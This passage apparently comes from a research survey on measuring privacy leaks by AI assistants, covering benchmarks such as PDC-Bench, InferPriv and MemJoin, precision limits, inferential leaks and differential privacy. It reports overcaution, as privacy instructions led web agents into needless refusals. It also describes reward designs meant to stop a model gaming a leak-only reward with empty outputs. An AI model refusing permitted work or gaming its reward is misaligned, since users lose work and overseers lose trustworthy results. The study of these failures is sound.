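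Stricter conventions give somewhat higher limits. Under the formula Beskorovainyi uses, the leak rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent after 300 trials without a leak. Lee and Lee tested a filter that removed protected fields before the model saw them. None of the 105 protected values got through, which they report as a leak rate below roughly 3.5 per cent rather than zero.

Both calculations treat the trials as independent. The 300 details in the worked comparison come from only 100 prompts. If a system tends to leak either all the details in a prompt or none of them, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 300, and the limit would be about 3 per cent.

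Running more trials on one kind of text can't show how a system handles another. Lee and Lee also tried their filter on 16 harder cases, such as those where the protected value was in free text or a scanned attachment instead of its own field. A literal search could detect the value in seven of these, and the filter let it through in all seven. Maya's prompt is free text, so she could learn very little from a perfect score on separate fields.

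### Why leakage needs retention beside it

An empty email leaks nothing. Judged by leaks alone, it would beat both A and B, although Maya would still have no Thursdays off.

Training can push a model towards this kind of empty success if the reward depends only on leaks. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues gave their rewriter the lowest possible reward for any leak or empty output. Otherwise, the reward rose with the share of necessary details that the rewrite kept. Without that last part, a rewrite consisting of a few harmless words would have received the highest reward.

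Milder forms of this problem appear when developers ask a model to be careful. Zharmagambetov and colleagues added privacy instructions and worked examples to the prompts of several web agents from 2024. GPT-4o's share of tasks without a leak rose from 63.8 to 91.5 per cent, but its completion rate fell from 45.5 to 41.5 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rate fell about as much, from 35.0 to 30.9 per cent, but its share of tasks without a leak rose by only 3.3 points because it had leaked little to begin with. The researchers found that most of the lost tasks were needless refusals, such as declining to comment on a post. Measuring only leaks would have shown an improvement for both models and missed the drop in completed tasks.

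An agent that fails at a task can still leak private information. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, sorts each attempt by whether the agent finished the task and whether it leaked. GPT-5.4 failed without leaking in 50.4 per cent of attempts, which partly explains its low leak rate, and both failed and leaked in another 5.1 per cent. For Kimi K2.6, the figures were 34.2 and 22.2 per cent.

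Some researchers combine the two sides into one score. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) counts an output as complete only if it contains every required keyword and no restricted one. Again assuming independence, system A would succeed on 0.9³ × 0.4³, or 4.7 per cent of prompts, and system B on 0.98³ × 0.95³, or 80.7 per cent. This score ranks the systems correctly, but it gives the same result to an email that omits the appointment and one that reveals the depression. Researchers should still report the separate rates, because the difference would matter a great deal to Maya.

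Evaluators measure retention with the same matching methods as leakage, so a matcher that is too lenient will count details as retained when a reader could not find them in the text. Even a correct match shows only that the detail is present. *GuardianAgentFlow* therefore treats the retention of required phrases as a proxy for doing the task. Maya's email could mention Thursdays and the medical appointment and still read as though she were announcing a single absence, so evaluators also have to check that it makes the request she intended.

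## Limiting how precisely a detail may be shared

Guo and colleagues found that people accept vague disclosures more readily than detailed ones. Counting each detail as either disclosed or withheld ignores how precisely it is shared. Users can express a preference about precision with a precision limit, a mark that gives the most specific form in which a recipient may learn a detail. For example, a recipient may learn the country where someone was born but not the city. Maya might write, "You can say it's a medical appointment, but nothing more specific than that."

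### Levels and limits

*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* puts such limits into a form that a program can check. Its researchers arrange the possible values of an attribute in a tree, with the broadest values at the top. For places, the levels are continent, country, state and city, numbered 1 to 4, so a higher number means a more precise value. Three levels decide each case:

- κ (kappa) is the level of the private value, which the model can see.
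- τ (tau) is the most precise level that the user permits.
- *d* is the most precise level that a reader can identify from the model's answer.

The answer violates the limit if *d* > τ. If *d* = κ, the model has disclosed the private value itself. If τ < *d* < κ, the answer is vaguer than the private value but still too precise, which the researchers call semantic leakage. An answer that reveals nothing ranks below every level, so it cannot violate any limit. A complete ban also puts τ below every level, so even naming the continent would violate it.

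The table applies this to someone born in San Francisco who permits sharing only the country, and to Maya, who permits sharing only "a medical appointment". The levels in Maya's column are invented for this example.

| Level | Birthplace (κ = 4, τ = 2) | Maya's Thursdays (κ = 3, τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North America: allowed | A medical appointment: allowed |
| 2 | United States: allowed | A mental health appointment: violation |
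| 3 | California: violation | Treatment for depression: violation |
| 4 | San Francisco: violation | |

"California" would be acceptable if the limit were the state, so whether a word is a violation depends on the limit. A false answer can also break a limit. If the model wrongly wrote that the person came from Los Angeles, the benchmark would count this as disclosing California, because a reader could still correctly conclude that the person came from that state. Similarly, "treatment for anxiety" would be false in Maya's case but would still reveal to her manager that the appointment concerns her mental health.

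Maya's original instructions allowed mention of the appointment and protected the depression, but didn't cover "a mental health appointment", which is more specific than the first and less specific than the second. An evaluator would have to apply the norm to that phrase, and would probably decide it shouldn't be shared because her manager doesn't need to know. A precision limit would remove this doubt by protecting everything more specific than the permitted form.

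The researchers also measure how much an answer narrows the possibilities. Let *A*(*x*) be the number of most specific values that belong to *x*. For a disclosed value *o*, a private value *s* and the whole tree *r*, the score is

γ(*o*) = (log *A*(*r*) − log *A*(*o*)) / (log *A*(*r*) − log *A*(*s*))

The score runs from 0 for no disclosure to 1 for disclosing the private value itself. The benchmark's tree has 65 cities, of which ten are in the United States and two in California, so "United States" scores about 0.45 and "California" about 0.83. California scores this high only because the tree leaves out nearly all of its cities. The score also doesn't measure the risk that somebody will identify the person, because it ignores how common each value is. Far fewer people are 100 years old than 21, so revealing an age of 100 makes a person much easier to identify.

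Places are easy to arrange in a tree from general to specific, but health details are harder. Maya's manager would learn something from "therapy", "a long-term condition" or "a standing appointment", but none of these is clearly more or less precise than "mental health". The benchmark covers only places, ages, race and ethnicity, and occupations.

### How often models exceeded the limit

GPT-4o wrote the test's fictional profiles, each with one private value. One profile describes Leila Chen, a product manager born and raised in San Francisco. The tested model received a profile, a limit written as an ordinary sentence, and a task, such as summarising Chen's career in three bullet points. One limit allowed the model to mention the country if the task required it, but not the state or city. Some prompts had no limit, for comparison.

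Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 16,105 prompts. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so it might have done better with more time to check its answers.

Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, determined what each answer revealed. On average, the models broke the limit in 10.0 per cent of cases according to GPT-4o and 13.7 per cent according to Sonnet. Answers that were vaguer than the private value but still too precise made up 62 per cent of the violations GPT-4o found and about 54 per cent of those Sonnet found. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest violation rate according to GPT-4o, at 6.5 per cent, while GPT-5 had the lowest according to Sonnet, at 9.6 per cent.

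The average combines very different rates for different kinds of information. By GPT-4o's count, the models broke 28.3 per cent of limits on occupation, 6.9 per cent on age, 3.1 per cent on places and 1.3 per cent on race and ethnicity. The effect of the permitted level also varied, as these violation rates for profiles with the most specific private values show.

| Limit | Private value is a city | Private value is a job title |
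|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 8.6% | 30.8% |
| Continent, or sector | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| Country, or occupational field | 0.6% | 24.6% |
| State, or type of role | 0.7% | 15.7% |

The models were therefore very good at cases like the San Francisco example, where they may name the country but not the city. They had much more trouble with occupations, where vaguer limits were generally harder to follow, because it is hard to describe someone's work without revealing more than the sector. Under a complete ban, one model wrote that a special-education teacher "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs", which reveals the job without naming it. Maya's request should be one of the easier cases, since an email about Thursdays gives the assistant little reason to describe her treatment.

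Limits changed what the models wrote. The researchers compared each model's answers to the same task with and without a limit. In 51,122 pairs, the answer without the limit was more precise than the limit allowed. In 81.7 per cent of those pairs, the answer with the limit complied.

Complete bans also made the answers less useful. GPT-4o rated answers under a ban about half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than answers without one. But GPT-4o was given the full profile and not told about the ban, so it may have rated some answers lower for leaving out what the user had forbidden.

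### What counts as revealing a level

The headline rates depend on how much the evaluator expects a reader to work out. The judges applied three standards:

- **Certain:** the text states the value or necessarily implies it, as "the capital of Japan" implies Tokyo.
- **Inferred:** a reader can also draw conclusions from facts about the person, such as South Korea from a degree at Seoul National University.
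- **Stereotype:** a reader can also guess from names, tastes or customs.

The average violation rate, as counted by GPT-4o, was 1.9 per cent under the first standard, 10.0 per cent under the second and 19.9 per cent under the third. The researchers use the second for their main results. The first would be too lenient for Maya, because her manager would learn a lot from an email that mentioned weekly sessions with a psychiatrist, even if it didn't state that she has a mental illness. The third would often penalise a model for printing somebody's name, which few users would mean to forbid.

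The second standard still allows some stereotyping. One of its rules lets the judge infer a continent from a name, such as Asia from "Li Ming", although a person called Li Ming could easily have been born in California. This may partly explain why complete bans on geography failed so much more often than limits at the continent level, since under this rule a name alone could break a ban but could never reveal a country. The judges' instructions also include an example about career length that contradicts one of the rules, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the judgements about age too precise.

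An exact search for the private value would have missed 81.5 per cent of the violations that GPT-4o found and 84.7 per cent of those that Sonnet found, because most violations don't include that value. Such a search is therefore a poor way to check a precision limit.

The judges were better than exact search but far from reliable. Eight people labelled 400 answers, and the level they chose matched GPT-4o's in 86.7 per cent of cases and Sonnet's in 82.1 per cent. Agreement was high partly because most answers revealed nothing, and those are easier to agree on. People found only 24 violations in the 289 labelled answers where one was possible. At detecting these, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 57.1 per cent and Sonnet 61.5 per cent, compared with 29.4 per cent for exact search. The same two models scored only 25.6 and 31.4 per cent when the researchers just asked them to guess the attribute and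 then looked for the private value, so the detailed instructions and the tree seem to help.

GPT-4o could have got its score by catching 14 of the 24 violations and raising 11 false alarms. It would then have flagged 25 answers, so its overall violation rate would be almost right even though it misjudged 21 answers. This makes the benchmark better suited to comparing large groups of answers than to deciding whether one email broke a limit. The human labels are also an uncertain reference, because on ten answers that all eight people labelled, pairs of annotators chose the same level only 56.6 per cent of the time under the second standard.

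### When the task asks for what the limit forbids

Under a complete ban on occupational information, the violation rate was 0.2 per cent when the task was to recommend productivity habits, 57.7 per cent when it was to suggest professional certifications, and 68.7 per cent when it was to describe the person's professional background. The last two tasks call for information that the ban excludes.

If a user bans all mention of a person's work and then asks for an account of their career, a model can't fully follow both instructions. The high rate therefore shows which instruction the models tended to follow, rather than how careful they were. They could have withheld the occupation and explained the problem, but only 1.6 per cent of answers in such cases mentioned a conflict. Protecting a detail should take priority over completing the task, so most of the models chose wrongly, and they didn't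 warn the user.

Models often fail to mention conflicts on other subjects too. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested contradictory instructions about things like length and wording, such as a request for an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well when asked whether a prompt contained a conflict, with an F1 score of 87.3 per cent. But when simply given the task, it told the user about the conflict in only 45 per cent of cases. GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5 per cent of cases with one or two conflicts.

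He and colleagues also found that when two instructions conflicted, models were more likely to follow the later one. PDC-Bench always puts the limit before the task, which may have raised its violation rates in these cases. Maya might do better to put her limit at the end of her prompt, although neither study tested whether order matters for privacy limits.

Asking models to look for conflicts helps, but it also causes false alarms. Given this instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96 per cent of the prompts with a conflict and 40 per cent of those without one. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on 84 and 22 per cent, respectively. An assistant that questioned two in five requests that had no conflict would soon cause the privacy fatigue that Flemings and colleagues warn about.

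Editing tasks create a less obvious conflict. One model had to suggest improvements to a profile without mentioning the person's age. It offered a version without the age, but its answer still broke the limit because it first quoted the original sentence, "I am a 40-year-old software architect".

### Permission and need

A precision limit controls how much a model may reveal about a subject, but not whether it should mention the subject. PDC-Bench therefore has a separate measure for "unnecessary exposure", which is any disclosure of the attribute in a task that doesn't need it. This occurred in 26 per cent of answers to such tasks overall, and in 38 per cent when the prompt had no limit.

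The difference matters most for decisions in which using somebody's age or race may be illegal. On tasks about hiring, loans, housing and the like, 24 per cent of answers revealed the person's age or ethnicity at some level of precision, although the models broke only 0.3 per cent of the limits that permitted a vaguer form. In one hiring recommendation, a model praised a 75-year-old for "over five decades of professional practice". This was not a violation, because the limit allowed the model to give her age by decade, but an employer would learn from it that she was near or past retirement age.

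Some of this exposure is hard to avoid. The researchers class age as unnecessary for rewriting a profile as a self-introduction, yet any account of a long career suggests roughly how old someone is. They also include advice on insurance and retirement, though they acknowledge it is hard to give without referring to age. The 26 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to how often models mention personal attributes than to how often those mentions are inappropriate.

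The researchers also tested prompts that explicitly allow full detail. On tasks that didn't need the attribute, disclosure rose from 38.0 per cent without any instruction to 75.0 per cent. On tasks that did need it, disclosure rose less, from 64.4 to 80.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that models may treat permission as encouragement.

The prompt's wording may also explain this. For places, it asked the model to respond "including specific city names and geographic details where relevant". This is closer to a request than a permission, so a model that followed it could reasonably include more. The researchers acknowledge that "where relevant" may also have led the models to treat more details as relevant, and that they can't separate this from the effect of permission. A plainer sentence, such as "you may mention the city", might have had a smaller effect. Until somebody tests that, a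 user who wants to allow a detail without encouraging it could add "only if he needs it".

Even a vague version of a detail can be more than the task needs. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least a prompt could reveal without making the answer worse. Their program could remove each private detail, replace it with something vaguer or keep it. When GPT-5 answered real users' prompts, the program could remove 85.7 per cent of the details and make another 8.6 per cent vaguer, but had to keep the remaining 5.7 per cent unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict the best choice for each detail, the models tended to choose a vaguer version where removal would have worked. The program put the original details back into the answer before checking its quality, so the figures measure what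 the model needed to see rather than what a reader of the finished text would need.

### Getting models to choose the right level

PDC-Bench does not count an answer as a violation for being too vague. But when the user has set no limit, the model has to choose how precise to be, and then being too vague is an error that matters, as is being too precise.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, measured how often models are too precise or too vague when they say where a photograph was taken. An exact location may be fine for a famous landmark but not for a private home. People had labelled each image with the appropriate level of detail: less specific than a country, a country or city, or an exact place. Llama 3.2 11B was too precise for 40.7 per cent of the images and too vague for 20.6 per cent. Adding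 a privacy policy to the prompt reduced the share of answers that were too precise to 23.9 per cent but raised the share that were too vague to 40.7 per cent. The model therefore chose the right level slightly less often with the policy than without it.

A simple classifier used the model's internal activity, recorded before it had written anything, to predict the right level of detail for 58.4 per cent of images, whereas the model's own answers were at the right level for 38.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues used such predictions to push the model's activity towards less or more detail. This raised the share of answers at the right level to 54.3 per cent and made both too much and too little detail less common, although 28.0 per cent of answers were still too precise.

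*Contextual Candour* instead trains models to adjust their answers to the reader's role, an approach it calls graduated disclosure. The model sees a complete record and the role of the person asking. One data set uses invented business records with eight layers of sensitivity. An intern may learn only the first layer, an analyst the first three, a manager the first six and an executive all eight. A second data set uses hospital records with six layers and three roles.

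In one hospital example, the trained model's answer to a request for a patient's test results depends on who asks. Administrative staff learn only that the patient had several tests. Support staff learn what some of the tests were for, including a possible brain tumour, and medical staff learn the measurements. The answer to support staff shows how hard these boundaries can be to judge. They are allowed to see the patient's history and symptoms but not diagnostic information, and telling them that doctors were looking for a brain tumour comes very close to revealing that information.

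The training repeats four steps.

1. The model writes four answers to the same question.
2. An LLM judge estimates how much of each answer comes from the low, middle and high layers, how many figures it contains and how deep it goes. An answer earns more if this profile suits the role, and loses points for too little detail as well as too much.
3. The judge also compares the answer with facts that the role must not learn. It deducts most for an exact disclosure, slightly less for a paraphrase and less again for an approximation, such as a rounded figure.
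4. The training method, called GRPO, makes the higher-scoring answers more likely in future.

The small model Qwen 2.5 14B leaked in 46.5 per cent of its answers about the business records when given only written instructions. Training reduced this to 6.3 per cent and raised the share of factually correct answers from 89.6 to 96.4 per cent. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, leaked in 17.9 per cent with instructions alone. These rates appear to include answers to executives, which can't be leaks because executives may see everything. If so, the trained model's rate for the other three roles would be about 8.4 per cent, since executives asked a quarter of the questions.

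On the hospital records, training reduced Qwen's leak rate from 58.1 to 9.7 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 45.2 to 38.4 per cent. The researchers used the same judge for training and testing, which could have made their method look better than it was, but a judge from another company gave the trained Qwen model an even lower leak rate on the business records. Three people also checked 30 answers, and their majority verdict on whether each one leaked matched the judge's for 29.

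Both parts of the reward mattered. Without the deductions for leaks, the trained Qwen model leaked in 31.2 per cent of answers. Without the reward for suiting answers to the role, it leaked in 29.8 per cent and gave everyone, from interns to executives, short answers of about 50 to 60 words.

Shorter answers also leak less. When the researchers asked for no more than 50 words, the untrained model's leak rate fell by almost half, to 23.9 per cent. The trained model's leak rate was only 2.4 per cent at a similar answer length, so brevity does not explain all of the improvement.

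This method suits a hospital or company with stable rules better than it suits Maya. Its roles are nested, so each higher role may learn everything the lower ones may. Maya's preferences need not be nested. She might tell a friend about her depression but not her salary, while her manager knows her salary and must not learn about the depression. The method also fixes the policy during training, whereas Maya can set a new limit in every prompt. Her assistant has to follow a limit it has never seen, and none of the eleven models in PDC-Bench did that reliably.

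## Testing whether permitted text reveals a protected detail

Suppose Maya's assistant writes to her manager, "I have an appointment with my therapist every Thursday." The email follows her instructions word for word because it never mentions depression, but her manager would probably still guess that she has it. This is an inferential leak, a disclosure in which readers can work out the protected detail from text that does not state it. Deleting explicit details does little to prevent such leaks. *Beyond PII* notes that tools for removing names of people and cities are not very effective when, for example, a landmark reveals the city.

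Authorised facts can also reveal a protected detail. Maya has allowed the assistant to mention her weekly medical appointment, which makes it somewhat more likely that she has depression. An evaluator who counted everything her manager concluded as a leak from the email would penalise the assistant for following her instructions.

### What the text adds

The evaluator can separate the two effects by measuring the added leak: the change in a reader's odds on the protected fact beyond what the authorised facts alone support. The odds are the probability that the fact is true divided by the probability that it is false. If *D* is the protected fact, *A* the authorised facts and *T* the text, then

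added leak = odds(*D* given *A* and *T*) / odds(*D* given *A*)

A value of 1 means that the text added nothing. The table works this out for Maya's manager, with invented probabilities.

| What the manager has learned | Belief that Maya has depression | Odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8% | 0.087 | |
| She has weekly medical appointments | 30% | 0.43 | 4.9 |
| She calls the person she sees "my therapist" | 85% | 5.67 | 13.2 |

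Only the factor of 13.2 counts as a leak from the email. If the assistant had written "a medical appointment every Thursday", the manager's estimate would have stopped at 30 per cent, which follows from what Maya allowed. The factor of 4.9 is still a reason to warn her, because she may not have realised how much the appointment suggests. She might then prefer the assistant to write "a regular commitment".

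Odds are convenient here because, under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies them by a fixed factor, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if the fact were true than if it were false. The evaluator doesn't know what Maya's manager already suspects, but can use the same factor for "my therapist" whatever that is. If the authorised facts had left him only 5 per cent sure, the phrase would have raised that to about 41 per cent.

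Statisticians who study the release of official data have faced the same problem. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects to comparing people's beliefs before and after a release, because this treats everything they learn as a privacy violation, including general facts like the link between smoking and cancer. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) instead defines a breach as someone drawing different conclusions about a person than they would have if that person's data had not been used. For Maya, the equivalent is to compare the real email with one that contains only the authorised facts.

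The factor isn't enough by itself, because a tenfold increase from 0.1 per cent only reaches about 1 per cent. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, let the tolerable increase depend on the starting point. They use the ratio of an adversary's odds on a sensitive fact when a person is in a data set to the odds when the person is not. In their example, an agency accepts a tenfold rise if this ratio starts very low, but at most a doubling if it starts at one. An evaluator of emails could similarly report both the factor and the reader's final belief.

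### Replies written with and without the secret

*InferPriv* makes this kind of comparison for assistants that handle routine messages, such as hotel bookings and dinner plans. Its researchers invented ten people and gave the assistant 27 statements about each, on topics such as work, diet and shopping, plus three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute. The ten attributes included type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, insomnia, two religions and financial distress.

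The assistant replied to an ordinary message, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the reply and guessed the sender's private attributes. As a control, the assistant also replied without the three sensitive records. The researchers measured how often the guesser named the attribute from the control replies and subtracted that rate from the rate for the original replies, so that lucky guesses and clues in the person's other details would not count as leaks.

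The researchers also excluded cases where the task required the sensitive information. Three models extracted the explicit constraints from each record, such as a time when the user was unavailable, and judged whether a reply to each message had to respect them. The models agreed on 94.5 per cent of 660 judgements, and the researchers settled the remaining 36 by hand. They scored only the 98 combinations of attribute and task where the reply needed none of the constraints in the sensitive records.

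In one case, a coordinator invites Paula Phillips, who has type 1 diabetes, to a conference and asks if the hotel should know about any special requirements. GPT-6.1 Sol's reply includes a request for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". The reply doesn't mention diabetes, but diabetes is the guesser's first guess. From the control replies, the guesser infers only that Paula is vegetarian.

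The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies leaked. The rates for inferred leaks count only the guesser's first guess, with the control rate subtracted.

| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
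| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

When instructed not to overshare, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but they still revealed it indirectly. More reasoning had a similar effect. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 18.1 per cent of cases at low effort and 4.9 per cent at high effort, while the inferred rate fell only from 42.2 to 35.4 per cent. Removing the attribute's name from the stored records barely changed the inferred rate, which with the privacy prompt was 20.6 per cent without the name and 21.0 per cent with it.

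The gap between naming and inferring depends partly on how the researchers defined naming. They detected it with a short list of words, such as "diabetes", "diabetic", "type 1" and "T1D" for diabetes. Paula's insulin therefore counts as an indirect clue, as do "keep kosher" for Judaism and "halal meal" for Islam. Many readers would call these plain disclosures, and a good LLM judge might well have caught them. Other clues are subtler, such as a request for less salt or a quiet room. The paper doesn't report how many leaks of each kind there were.

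The necessity rule is also strict, because it covers only constraints that the records state outright, although someone who injects insulin plainly needs somewhere cold to keep it. The researchers reply that the assistant could ask for a refrigerator without giving the reason. That works for Paula, but not for someone who wants a kosher meal, because the request itself hints at their religion. Many users would still want the assistant to make that request. None of the invented users had said what could be shared, so the benchmark can't separate leaks from disclosures they would have welcomed. The researchers suggest that the assistant explain the risk and ask for approval, which would show whether the user accepts the disclosure.

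With the privacy prompt, the share of replies that met every necessary constraint fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. This small drop may understate the harm to the replies, because the measure excludes anything the rule calls unnecessary and so would not count the loss of Paula's refrigerator.

An evaluator could adapt the design to Maya by running the assistant twice, once with her full prompt and once without the sentence about depression. Both prompts would include the authorised appointment. If the guesser named depression much more often after reading emails written from the full prompt, the difference would come from wording that the assistant added because the prompt mentioned depression.

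### Choosing the reader

The result also depends on who does the guessing. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, tested how far such choices affect the evaluation of texts from which an editor has removed personal details. Let *p* be the probability that the guesser gives to the true value after reading the text, and π the probability it gives without the text. Their score is

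(*p* − π) / (1 − π)

with any negative result set to zero. If π is instead the manager's belief after the authorised facts, Maya's email scores (0.85 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.79.

Duong and colleagues show that false text can get a good score on this test. In clinical case descriptions, they replaced words that revealed the patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she". The swapped texts had the best privacy score of any they compared, because the guesser was confidently wrong. When the researchers told it about the swap, its average probability for the correct sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. Maya's assistant could improve its score in the same way by writing "physiotherapy", which would make her manager less suspicious, but the assistant would be lying to him in her name. An evaluator should therefore check separately that the email is true.

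Using a different model to guess the protected detail changed the results of 124 of 504 comparisons between texts. Only five of these changes reversed which text was more private. In the other 119, a difference became statistically significant or stopped being so. One guessing model may therefore be enough to rank systems roughly, but it provides only weak evidence that a particular email is safe.

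Text may contain clues that no ordinary reader would notice. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a specially trained attacker extracted full social security numbers from the harmless-looking outputs of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Maya's manager is unlikely to do this, but a guesser's failure to recover a protected detail doesn't prove that the text contains no information about it.

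### A limit for every reader

Differential privacy, developed for publishing statistics about groups of people, is a mathematical guarantee that can cover readers whom nobody has tested. It requires that a published result be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. A number called ε (epsilon) sets how much the likelihood may differ, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

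In Profile-DP, Li and colleagues adapted this guarantee to profiles with facts marked as shared or withheld. Their definition treats as public the user's request, the names of the profile fields, the marks and every shared fact. Take any two profiles, *u* and *u*′, that agree on all of this and differ only in their withheld facts. For every possible set *S* of released profiles, the program *M* must satisfy

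Pr[*M*(*u*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*u*′) in *S*]

The released profile is therefore about as likely under one set of withheld facts as under another. Because the shared facts are the same in both cases, the guarantee limits the added leak, which is what the release reveals beyond those shared facts. It also covers anything a model later writes from the released profile, as long as the model has no other access to the withheld facts.

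ε is easiest to understand when the secret has only two values, such as whether Maya has depression. The release can be at most e^ε times as likely under one value as under the other, so by Bayes' rule it can multiply a reader's odds that she has depression by at most e^ε. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) surveys several results of this form. With ε = 1, the odds can grow by a factor of at most 2.72, so a belief of 30 per cent can rise to at most about 54 per cent. With ε = 2, the maximum factor is 7.4, and the same belief can reach 76 per cent. An increase as large as the one from "my therapist" would need an ε of at least 2.6.

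The simpler of Li and colleagues' two programs works in four steps.

1. It copies the shared facts unchanged.
2. It divides ε equally among the withheld facts that have a fixed public list of categories, such as 12 for occupation and 18 for location. It deletes withheld facts that have no such list.
3. It scores each category from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches the true value.
4. It picks a category at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε*s*/2), where *s* is the category's score and ε is the share given to that fact.

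Suppose a withheld occupation has an ε of 2, the correct category scores 1, and the other 11 categories score 0. The program would release the correct category about 20 per cent of the time and each of the others about 7 per cent, so a reader could never be sure that the released category was the true one.

The second program also chooses related facts together, favouring plausible combinations, and blurs some shared facts that would reveal a withheld one. On 500 profiles taken from real requests, with invented sharing preferences, it disclosed at most 35 per cent of the withheld facts at any setting. It kept 89 per cent of the shared facts, compared with 98 per cent for the simpler program.

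The guarantee explains little of this protection. Li and colleagues tested values of ε from 2 to 8,192. According to Pathiraja and Reiter, the literature recommends values below 1, although people often use larger ones. At ε = 64, the guarantee allows the odds to increase by a factor with 28 digits, so the formal limit is meaningless. Yet the second program disclosed only 14.9 per cent of the withheld facts at that setting, compared with 96 per cent for unprotected profiles. The protection must have come mainly from replacing specific facts with broad and sometimes wrong categories.

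Those wrong categories can give the model that answers the request false information about the user. In one release at ε = 64, the simpler program turned a user's internships in European cultural projects into "plant and machine operators". It is also unclear how much the released details helped, since the LLM judge on balance preferred answers written with no profile to those written from the full one.

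For Maya, the main limitation is that the guarantee takes public information as its starting point. It doesn't prevent the rise from 8 to 30 per cent, because that comes from a shared fact. It wouldn't protect her prompt as she typed it either, because she mentions her depression in the request, which Profile-DP treats as public. In the tests, another model had first reduced each user's message to a plain instruction. If Maya's depression were in a stored profile instead, the program would delete it, since it has no list of categories for health.

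### Facts from separate conversations

An assistant with a long memory can itself infer a protected detail from separate conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. Later, the user finds a directory entry showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. No conversation alone reveals that the user will attend counselling there on that date, but together they do. The assistant might then mention the counselling in an ordinary document such as a packing list.

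The paper's benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind, and none of their tasks needs the secret. Three models checked each case. All three had to agree that no single conversation revealed the secret, and at least two had to find it in the full history. The researchers also broke one of the links between the conversations and required all three models to reject the secret in that version.

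Six memory systems stored the conversations and passed up to five stored items to the model Qwen3.5 9B, which wrote three answers per case. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. This happened in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system, in 22.9 per cent when the model saw the full history, and in none when it saw no history.

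Another experiment shows why checking each fact separately is not enough. The researchers replaced the names and labels that connected one record to another, and compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible. A filter that looked only for those three facts would have found no difference, but disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 per cent with one memory system and from 15.0 to 1.9 per cent with another.

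The researchers tried several other protections on the same two systems. A stronger privacy instruction reduced disclosure only from 13.9 to 13.2 per cent in one system but roughly halved it in the other. Masking personal values stopped all disclosures but reduced completed tasks from about 20 to 5 per cent in the first system and from 18 to 7 per cent in the second. A separate model that removed forbidden details from finished answers worked best, reducing disclosure to at most 0.3 per cent. However, it had been told what each task permitted, which a real assistant would know only if the user had told it.

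These rates are a rough guide at best, because the assistants completed at most about a fifth of the tasks from retrieved memory and the researchers have not yet had people check the answers systematically. The definition of disclosure is also too narrow to count an answer that reveals the counselling but omits the place and date, although the counselling is the part that matters to most users.

Maya's manager could combine messages in the same way. Suppose three emails each contain an independent clue that doubles the odds of depression. Any one of them would raise his belief from 30 to 46 per cent, but all three would raise it to 77 per cent. An evaluator should therefore consider what the recipient has already received. Similarly, in Profile-DP, the values of ε add up when a program makes new random releases of the same facts. Three releases with ε = 1 could multiply the odds by up to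 about 20, whereas reusing one release keeps the original limit.

### Where to stop counting

Readers can infer something about the writer from almost any text, so an evaluator who counted every inference as a leak would find leaks in almost all of it. One proposed limit is to exclude inferences that follow from general knowledge. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) responds to a paper that criticised the US census's privacy protections because census data still helped to predict people's ethnicity from their names and addresses. It compares such predictions with learning that smoking causes cancer. If we then hear that a man smokes, we can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, but the medical research did not violate his privacy.

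By this argument, nobody wrongs Maya by knowing that people with depression often see therapists, but the argument doesn't justify telling her manager that she sees one. The research on smoking reveals nothing about a particular man until someone discloses that he smokes, and the assistant's email discloses that kind of fact about Maya.

Philosophers disagree about what others may infer from facts a person has shared willingly. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it. In his example, Smith tells a doctor that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals kidney failure. The doctor does nothing wrong by inferring this, even if Smith would have preferred to hide it. Mainz adds that otherwise merely having a thought could violate somebody's rights.

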